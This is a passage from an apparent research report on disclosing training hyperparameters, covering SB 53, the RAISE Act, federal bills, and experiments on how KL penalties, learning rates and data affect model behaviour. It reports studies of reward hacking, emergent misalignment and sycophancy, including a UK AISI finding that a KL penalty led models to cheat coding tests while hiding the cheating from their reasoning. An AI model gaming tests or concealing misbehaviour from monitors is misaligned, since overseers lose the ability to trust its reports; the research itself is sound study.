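The last argument is that people who care about safety should ask for test results, because hyperparameters are a poor guide to what a model will do. The GPT-4 report supports this. OpenAI knew every setting it had used, and before training finished it predicted GPT-4's success on programming problems grouped by difficulty. The predictions were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. An outsider with a published table of hyperparameters would know less than OpenAI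 did and would probably make more mistakes.

Tests of the finished model can miss problems that nobody thought to look for, and they can't always show which stage of training caused a behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's ability in exams seemed to come mainly from pretraining, because the model did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Someone with access only to the finished model couldn't have made this comparison.

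Even if tests are better evidence, a developer could publish its hyperparameters as well. The arguments about testing and non-transfer show at most that publication would do little good, which is a reason not to require it. To justify withholding them, a developer must also argue that publication would do harm, either by revealing trade secrets or by enabling misuse.

### What American law requires

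American legislators have mostly asked frontier developers for safety plans and test results, and have not asked for training settings. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must separately publish a general framework for managing such risks.

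None of these items covers the training objective, the optimizer or any hyperparameter. A developer that falsely claimed to have removed a catastrophic risk through training might break the Act's ban on materially misleading statements, but it wouldn't have to publish the settings it used. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch".

The Act lets developers redact documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But the Act doesn't require developers to disclose hyperparameters, so a developer can leave them out without justifying the omission or keeping a record.

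New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly identical reporting duties and the same rule on redaction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The main difference for training details is that a new state office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The Act gives examples such as information after an incident, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the office could in principle ask for hyperparameters. It would then have to deal with claims of trade secrecy.

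Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, favors mandated transparency over prescriptive rules because the technology changes too fast for such rules. A statute that listed which hyperparameters to disclose would have the same problem. If it required the KL coefficient, for example, it would already be out of date for developers that have dropped the KL penalty. Legislators could avoid this by requiring developers to disclose the configuration file, whatever it contains.

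Two federal bills go further than the state laws in some respects.

| Measure | Status | Closest it comes to training settings | Trade-secret redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same, plus a power to consider new requirements | Yes |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced March 2026 | Training data, computing power and alignment efforts | No specific ground |
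| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Independent audits and assessments | Yes |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to disclose information about data, computing power, intended uses, performance on tests and efforts to align the model with a federal standard or the developer's own specification. The list has no entry for optimization, although the bill's opening lines refer to public information about "training data and algorithms" and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of the sponsors, describes it as covering "how the model is trained". The Federal Trade Commission, which would write the detailed rules, might be able to add optimization under the bill's broad reference to "documentation". Developers would then find it harder to refuse than in California, because the bill permits redaction only for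 security, public safety and compliance with federal law.

The bill exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If the Commission used a strict definition, the exemption would mainly cover developers like Ai2 that publish their settings anyway. A loose definition would let a company qualify by releasing only its weights.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on outside inspection. Large developers would hire independent auditors every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, and organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers. The department would also have to write rules for protecting trade secrets during these reviews. The public would get a transparency report on capabilities, uses, restrictions and risk assessments, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan,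 but developers could redact trade secrets. Hyperparameters would probably come up only in the inspections, if at all.

Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger bill that would require developers to guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senator Amy Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which again focuses on the finished product. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Their draft would override state AI laws, as would an earlier House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Either draft could take away the New York office's power to ask for training details before the office could use it.

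## How much hyperparameters change what a stated objective produces

Controlled experiments show that hyperparameters sometimes affect a model's behaviour a lot, mostly by determining how far training moves the model from its starting point. A model card that omits them can therefore leave out information that readers need. But there are also wide ranges in which changing a value does almost nothing, and in many cases the data or the reward matters more.

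### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the usual reinforcement learning objective (expected reward minus a KL penalty) is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for finding a maximum under a constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

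$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into one constant Z, gives the formula behind the earlier flattery example:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

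Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the usual answer, which earns a reward of 0, with probability 0.9, and a rarer answer, which earns a reward of 1, with probability 0.1. The odds of the rewarded answer start at 1 to 9, and training to the optimum multiplies them by e^(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
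| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

A published β is still hard to interpret by itself. Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Some papers also use β as the weight on the penalty, while *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses 1/β, so a larger β there means more pressure to raise the reward. A reader who sees "β = 0.1" without the formula can't tell whether the penalty has a weight of 0.1 or 10.

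### Stopping before the optimum

Real runs stop short of this optimum, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how close they get.

Take the same two answers and remove the KL penalty. The optimum is now to give the rewarded answer every time. Let a single adjustable number z, called a logit, control its probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, and s stands for the learning rate times the number of steps, then

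$$\frac{dz}{ds} = p(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \Big[\,2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}\,\Big]_{z_{\text{start}}}^{z_{\text{end}}}$$

A probability of 10% corresponds to z = −2.2, and 50% to z = 0. With these values, the probability of the rewarded answer reaches 50% when s is about 13.3, 90% at about 26.6, and 99% only at about 121. At a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 1,330 steps to reach 50% and 2,660 to reach 90%. Doubling the learning rate halves these step counts, so a reader needs both the learning rate and the number of steps.

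A KL penalty adds a pull back towards the reference model, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also finds in a related model of training with noisy rewards. In the two-answer example, the slope becomes

$$\frac{dz}{ds} = p(1-p)\,\big[\,1 - \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

z stops rising once it has increased by 1/β, the optimum in the table. But with β = 0.1, the probability of the rewarded answer is only 50% when s is about 14.7. If the developer stopped training there and published its β, a reader who applied the formula would expect a probability over 99.9%.

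These numbers don't carry over to a real model, which has billions of weights, noisy gradients and an optimizer that rescales every update. But assuming small steps is reasonable. Tomihari treats effects that depend on the square of the learning rate as negligible because reinforcement learning typically uses low rates.

The reference model matters too. Some developers periodically replace it with the current version of the model being trained. If each round of training reaches its optimum, k rounds at a given β produce the same policy as one round at β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would therefore raise the probability of the rewarded answer above 99.9%, although the reported β would suggest 23%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared these resets with lowering β on a matching schedule. Lowering β worked notably better than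 keeping it fixed but not as well as the resets, even though the schedule and the resets have the same optimum in theory.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

The clearest experiments on behaviour use supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless instructions often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025) tested how much of this drop was due to the hyperparameters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on about 14,400 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and kept the loss and data fixed while varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients from several batches before each update).

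Better settings cut the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply from 15.96% to 4.62%, with similar scores for general helpfulness. The team trained for more epochs when the settings slowed learning, so the safer models had not simply learned less. The measurement is fairly crude, because it counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as unsafe.

*Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) also found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Batch size had a less regular effect. In fine-tuning on 100 Dolly examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. If the number of epochs was fixed, larger batches also meant fewer updates, so it is hard to tell which caused the effect.

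Data can matter more than any of these settings. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with 15,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA, unsafe replies fell to zero, a bigger improvement than all their tuning achieved. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divided Dolly into five subsets by predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, attacks succeeded only 13.9% of the time even after training on the riskiest subset, far less often than at higher rates. But the ranking of the subsets by attack success was the same at every rate.

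*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a difference in harm that a configuration file wouldn't reveal. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B several times for 250 steps with the same settings, random seed and target answers, changing only the wording of the instructions. The average harm score differed by 0.96 points between the mildest and most damaging rewrites. Training on the original wording left the score almost unchanged, at 1.00.

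Tuning hyperparameters doesn't always help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training models on another model's responses, which was meant to help them resist jailbreaks, made them more vulnerable. No learning rate tested improved overall safety, and the problem persisted when the team trained all the weights.

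### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing code with security holes, starts to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, for one epoch of 5,400 examples. A separate model then rated both copies' completions of 240 unrelated prompts on a scale of 0 to 10.

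With two random seeds per model, only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned both times. Three others did so with only one seed. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between the copies was a statistically insignificant 0.99 points with one seed and a significant 2.06 with the other. Two teams that each ran a different one of these seeds could have published opposite conclusions.

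Training length strongly affected whether the models became misaligned. They mostly learned to write insecure code first, and in five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned at step 8 of about 40, when it had learned at least 93% of the task. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so no single stopping point would be right for every run.

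Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't inspect intermediate checkpoints for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they cut its learning rate to 3% of the original, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. The checkpoint results warrant some caution because "safe" meant that the insecure and secure copies did not differ significantly, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

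Longer training can also undo a safeguard. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a method that restricts changes to selected internal features of a model. The method prevented emergent misalignment over one epoch, but the misalignment returned with continued training. The longer runs used a constant learning rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ instead of one that fell steadily from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. The two have the same average, so the total amount of updating in the first epoch was roughly the same.

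The shape of a learning-rate schedule may matter less than how closely the model ends up fitting the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They found no schedule that gave meaningfully better alignment at the same or lower training loss. In most of their experiments with different models and datasets, misalignment increased as the loss fell. Developers might therefore inform readers better by publishing the final training loss than by publishing only the schedule.

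The training method and the data also affect how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a misaligned teacher model passes its misalignment to a student through harmless-looking data, in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Misalignment transferred more strongly when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities than from its text alone. With the same teacher, changing the data changed how much misalignment the student picked up.

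### Changing the optimizer

There is less evidence on the choice of optimizer, and some of it concerns skills instead of safety. Most open models are pretrained with Adam, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reports that switching to Muon, a newer optimizer, for fine-tuning made performance worse. The mismatch appeared to disrupt what the model had learned in pretraining, and stronger updates did more damage. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, narrowed the performance gap. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model therefore has a practical reason to know which optimizer its developer used.

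*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its developer didn't intend. The paper compared training one policy on many prompts with training a separate policy for each prompt. Sharing a policy reduced hacking under some conditions and increased it under others. This reversal occurred with Adam, GRPO and plain gradient descent, but sharing became harmful at a much earlier point with plain gradient descent than with GRPO.

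### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the model being trained exploits the reward model's mistakes. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping the trained model's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably.

The KL penalty sometimes has a large effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with PPO and raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, this cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, not far above the 100 that the model averaged before reinforcement learning. On two other datasets, the average length barely changed (257 to 250 tokens, and 94 to 97). The researchers concluded that the reward models, which had learned to favour length, were the main cause of the long answers.

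In some newer experiments, the coefficient had little effect across a range of values. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against an automated judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight when measured by a stronger judge. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) used a weight of 10 because weights of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty. Such a result may only show that every value in the range was too small to matter.

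A KL penalty can also fail to prevent an exploit that the reference model already uses occasionally. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual form of KL divergence penalises a policy for producing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not for no longer producing good answers that the reference model would have given. The policy can therefore settle on the exploit with little penalty. Raising β to 1.0 didn't solve this, because it held back useful changes along with harmful ones. Similarly, in one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*, raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty held the model to a worse mix of answers than it would otherwise have learned.

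When the reward is pass or fail, training tends to concentrate on fewer correct answers as β falls. The formula predicts that a low β will remove wrong answers and keep the reference model's variety among the right ones, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often can't represent that distribution.

#### A penalty that hides reward hacking

The best evidence that a small KL penalty can change safety-relevant behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In June 2026, its Model Transparency team published follow-up experiments on coding problems that the models almost never solved honestly. The team told each model about ways to cheat the tests and asked it not to use them, but the models still learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

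For Olmo 3 32B, the team changed only the KL penalty and ran three seeds. The model's written reasoning generally described the cheating when there was no penalty, but with the penalty, the model consistently learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The penalty had a β of 0.02 and made up only about 2–3% of the loss. In a single run with Qwen-2.5-32B, the share of reasoning that didn't match the model's actions rose from about 70% to nearly 100%.

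The team's leading explanation is that the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards what the reference model would write, which is an honest attempt at the problem. The model can still cheat because it doesn't need to reason about how to cheat. When the team applied the penalty only to the code, the mismatch fell by about half.

The models trained without the penalty described their cheating openly, but they also had about three times the rate of misaligned behaviour on other tests. Developers may therefore have to choose between a model that is easier to monitor and one that misbehaves less widely, and outsiders can't tell which they chose without knowing whether they used the penalty. The UK AISI thinks companies that claim not to train on a model's reasoning should report whether they use penalties like this one.

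### When reward errors have heavy tails

In one theoretical case, also, no value of β solves the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, divide the measured reward into true usefulness plus an error. They consider a measured reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of nonsense one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 100,000. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 100 to the expected reward but only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. β would have to be roughly 17,000 for the penalty to outweigh the added reward. The model would be no more useful than before, since it would give the same answers as the reference model 99.9% of the time.

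Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an expected reward above any given level while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model below any given limit. The proof assumes that the reward has a finite mean under the reference model and depends only on the finished text. If true usefulness is light-tailed, such a policy can be no more useful than the reference model despite its high reward. The derivation of the optimum also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because the constant Z is infinite for every β.

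The theorem shows that bad policies of this kind exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the error is independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, the usefulness of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

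They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward. To interpret a KL coefficient, a reader therefore needs to know whether the reward's design includes a cap.

### Changing the data or the reward instead

Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, mostly attribute it to training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled at the DPO stage. The team then trained 15 models with DPO, using different pairs of models to write the chosen and rejected responses. The more the model that wrote the chosen responses exceeded the other in sycophancy, the more sycophantic the trained model was.

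*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) instead found that supervised fine-tuning generally produced the largest increase in sycophancy across three model families, and that preference training added little or nothing. On one of its tests, DPO raised sycophancy in Olmo 3 by only 3.3 percentage points. The two papers use different tests, so both could be right. Either way, a reader trying to explain why a model is sycophantic would learn more from the training data at each stage than from DPO's β.

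Changing only the reward design can have a large effect. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, trained Gemma 2B on a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. The usual method adds the two scores, so a very helpful answer can make up for being dangerous. The team penalised low harmlessness scores more heavily and gave less credit for improving scores that were already high. An automated judge preferred the new model on harmlessness in 75% of comparisons that weren't ties, and it was about as helpful as before. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the figure to 61%.

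The transformation has three hyperparameters, which the team chose by search. Resetting the one for low scores to its neutral value severely reduced helpfulness. Reward design and hyperparameters are therefore hard to separate, and a developer that disclosed only the general form of its reward would omit values that affect how the model behaves.

But a heavier penalty does not reliably stop models from exploiting loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated rule systems with loopholes and multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. The models kept adapting towards loopholes as long as the rules left some reward available. Adding a KL penalty made only a marginal difference.

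### Which settings readers need most

For supervised fine-tuning, readers most need the learning rate, number of steps and batch size, reported together, along with how the developer chose the final checkpoint. These values determine how far the model moved, and changing them produced the largest effects in experiments that held the objective and data fixed. The final training loss would also help. For a claim about safety, readers also need to know how many seeds the developer ran, because one seed can reverse the result.

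For reinforcement learning, readers also need the KL coefficient. They can interpret it only if they know the scale of the reward, the formula that defines the coefficient, which tokens are penalized, and which reference model was used, including any resets. The KL divergence the model reached would often be more informative than the coefficient, because it reflects both the penalty and the length of training. The optimizer matters less to most readers, as do the details of the schedule once they know the final loss.

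The top of this ranking is fairly firm for fine-tuning small open models, but the rest is tentative. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments once, with fixed settings, and that few have studied the learning rate or optimizer. Earlier papers it cites disagree about whether more epochs make a model more or less harmful. Most of the models discussed here have 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the effects could be larger or smaller in a frontier model that goes through many more stages of training. Varying the data, reward and settings in a single experiment on one model would rank them much more reliably than comparing separate papers.

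## What alignment papers leave out, and whether others can replicate them

Papers on alignment and reinforcement learning usually report far more hyperparameters than system cards do. Many give the learning rate, batch size and KL coefficient but leave out the number of seeds and the settings the team tried and rejected. Other teams have had trouble repeating some well-known results. Missing hyperparameters contributed, but data and training code were often missing too, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

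### What five papers report

Five papers from 2024 to 2026 show the pattern. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI experiment in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) belongs to a line of alignment research on how strong models can learn from weaker ones. The other three use similar algorithms to train models for reasoning or search: *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025), and *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

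The sample is only illustrative and includes no alignment paper from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't show how much the developers of the strongest closed models disclose in their research. In the table, "not listed" means the item is missing from the paper's account of its training settings, though it could still appear elsewhere in the paper or in released code.

| Paper | Learning rate | Batch size | Length of training | KL coefficient | Seeds | Ranges tried | Selection rule |
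|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 3 × 10⁻⁶ at every stage | 128 (SFT), 64 (reward model), 512 (PPO) | One epoch, one epoch, 1 million episodes | 0.05 | Four | No learning-rate search | Reports all seeds, including failures |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 10⁻⁶ | 512 or 128 | Not listed | 0 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Yu and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 512 | Shown on a graph | No penalty | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
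| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero model) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 10,400 steps | 0.001 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| *Negative Advantages* | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 512 | 205 or 410 steps | 0 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The left half of the table is nearly full, but few papers have entries in the right half. Some papers disclose more, such as the small study of SFT and DPO described earlier, which listed every learning rate and value of β it tested.

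Even a careful table can omit a setting. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has a separate table of reinforcement learning settings for each of three small models. Two of them give PPO's clipping limits as 0.2 and 0.28, but the one for Qwen3-1.7B has no entry for clipping, so someone repeating that run would have to guess whether the team used the same limits or the software's default.

One safety paper shows why the settings rejected during tuning matter. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that teaching models to use a search tool through reinforcement learning badly weakened their safety training. The team trained 16 configurations (four model sizes, two algorithms and two search setups), tuned each one "for stable reward improvement", and ran each with a single seed. The team argues that a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the results because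 they agree across all 16 configurations and the drops are large, at 68 percentage points or more.

That is a good argument that the effect is real, but it is less convincing about the size of the effect in any one configuration, because the team removed randomness only from how the finished model answers. The paper's reproducibility statement also gives the criterion for tuning but not the values tried, so a reader can't tell whether the team rejected settings that would have taught the models to search with less damage. This is a concern because gentler settings often preserved a model's refusals in the fine-tuning experiments discussed earlier.

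Authors also mean different things when they report seeds. Gauthier and colleagues write in their NeurIPS checklist that they ensured reproducibility by fixing random seeds and restricting some GPU operations that can vary from run to run. This helps someone repeat the same run, but it doesn't show whether a different seed would give the same result. Huang and colleagues tested that by training every model four times.

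Five papers are too few to show how common these gaps are, but AI agents may soon make a systematic audit practical. In the benchmark *RECLAIM* (2026), agents try to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, and a public website lists each attempt with its score and main reason for failure. Counting the failures attributed mainly to unreported settings, rather than to missing data or the agent's own mistakes, would give better evidence than a survey of what papers report.

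### Rebuilding an OpenAI experiment

In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts using people's preferences between pairs of summaries. Huang and colleagues chose to repeat this experiment because OpenAI's later work on training models to follow instructions, including InstructGPT (2022), had been hard for outsiders to reproduce. Summaries are short, so training is quick and bad results are easy to recognise.

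The team started with more information than most replicators have, because OpenAI had released the dataset, reference code and a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even so, the replication paper uses 25 numbered entries to explain how to make the method work. It doesn't rank them, and the team tested few of them in isolation, but getting some of them wrong would clearly ruin a run or change what it optimised.

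One such detail affects whether a model learns to stop writing. Every summary in the training data ends with a special marker. Software also adds filler to short texts so that all texts in a batch are the same length, and programmers commonly use the end marker as the filler. The training code excludes filler from the loss, so it also excludes the real end marker. The model then never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate filler marker.

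The end marker also determines the reward. A reward model produces a number at every token, but it is trained so that only the number at the end marker is meaningful. In one example from a 1-billion-parameter model, that number was 0.65, while numbers at other positions went as low as −7.04. Code that read the wrong position would train the policy on meaningless rewards. If a summary has no end marker within the 53-token limit, the software gives it a fixed reward of −1. The team inferred this rule from the behavior of OpenAI's released model and from the code for an older project. Because the −1 is part of the reward, a developer that left it out would be giving an incomplete description of the training objective.

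Another entry is to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO relies on the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, which should be exactly 1 before the first update. With dropout on, two calculations with the same weights give different probabilities, so the ratio is wrong from the start and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

The team tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Models trained with it wrote shorter summaries, and an automated judge preferred them less often. At equal lengths, models with and without whitening did about equally well. A reader comparing two papers might therefore attribute a difference in results to a better algorithm when one line of code caused it.

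The replication also shows why code is useful even when a paper gives the right formula. The original paper said the starting weights of the reward model's last layer were drawn from N(0, 1/(d+1)), where d is the width of the model. Huang and colleagues call this a typo because the code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1). It may just be a difference in notation, since some authors put the variance in that position and others put the standard deviation. For a model of width 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022 if 1/(d+1) is the variance and 0.0005 if it is the standard deviation, and the code shows that 0.022 is correct.

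Some details had little effect. For example, padding texts on the left instead of the right changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by about 0.0005, which the team considered negligible.

The replication achieved its main aim of showing that larger models gained more from the method. GPT-3.5, used as an automated judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately at each stage, but the replication used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three stages and all three model sizes. In this case, a team that got the rest of the pipeline right did not need the original learning rates.

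Results for the smallest model depended heavily on the seed. Two of the four runs with 1 billion parameters drifted very far from the starting model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These two runs scored higher on the training objective, which is the reward minus the penalty. But the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the text had no spaces between words. Even with every hyperparameter set correctly, a team that did only one run at that size could easily have concluded that the method doesn't work.

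### Defaults in open-source software

Most teams use an open-source RLHF package, so the default values that papers tend to omit can affect the teams' results.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* has a good example. PPO estimates each token's advantage with a formula that contains a hyperparameter λ:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here δ measures how much better or worse the outcome at one token was than the model's value network predicted, and γ is a discount factor, which Huang and colleagues set to 1. Most open-source versions of PPO set λ to 0.95. DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems with this value, but nearly as well with λ at 1.0.

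With λ at its default of 0.95, PPO's advantage estimate gives a prediction error 53 tokens later a weight of 0.95⁵³, or about 0.07. That is small but usable, and Huang and colleagues used 0.95 successfully for summaries of that length. An error 1,000 tokens later has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the final reward has almost no direct influence on the early steps of a long solution. The default can therefore fail on long responses even though it suits short ones. If a paper reports that GRPO outperforms PPO without giving λ, PPO's default λ might explain most of the difference.

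Whether the KL penalty is applied to the reward or to the loss can also matter. DeepSeek points out that PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, which penalises the total over the whole response and may discourage long answers. Two teams could therefore describe the same objective, use the same coefficient, and still get models that write at different lengths.

Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 publishes its training commands in the *open r1* repository, with a note that they suit one machine with eight H100 chips. Users with different hardware may need to adjust the batch size and the number of batches they combine into each update.

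### DAPO and the 17-point gap

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely through reinforcement learning, in January 2025. In March, Yu and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published a detailed account of trying to match one of DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from another company, and scored 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Yu and colleagues started from the same model and used plain GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek reported using, but scored 30%.

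The team blamed missing information, writing that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model and DeepSeek's technical report concealed key technical details and that other groups had run into similar difficulties. It then added five changes one after another and reached 50%.

| Change | Score after the change | Gain | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | | |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 | Which responses count towards the loss |
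| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 | A hyperparameter, from 0.2 to 0.28 |
| Penalise very long responses gradually | 41 | 3 | The reward |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 42 | 1 | The weight of each token in the objective |
| Skip prompts with all right or all wrong answers | 50 | 8 | Which prompts the model learns from |

The first change corrects how responses cut off at the maximum length are penalized. By default, they get a bad reward even if their reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues initially left these responses out of the loss, which made training much more stable. They later added a penalty that starts above 16,384 tokens and grows linearly, reaching −1 at 20,480 tokens.

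Raising the clipping limit lets training increase the probability of unlikely tokens faster. Suppose the model gives a promising next token a probability of 1%. With the usual limit of 0.2, the training objective doesn't reward raising it above 1.2% until the model generates new responses. The limit has no real effect on a token that already has a probability of 90%, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Training therefore favours what the model already does, and its responses quickly become nearly identical. The new limit of 0.28 allows a rise to 1.28%, and this small difference adds up over thousands of updates.

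The new averaging rule gives every token the same weight, as in the earlier example of responses with four and seven tokens. It added only one point, but the team kept it because it made training more stable.

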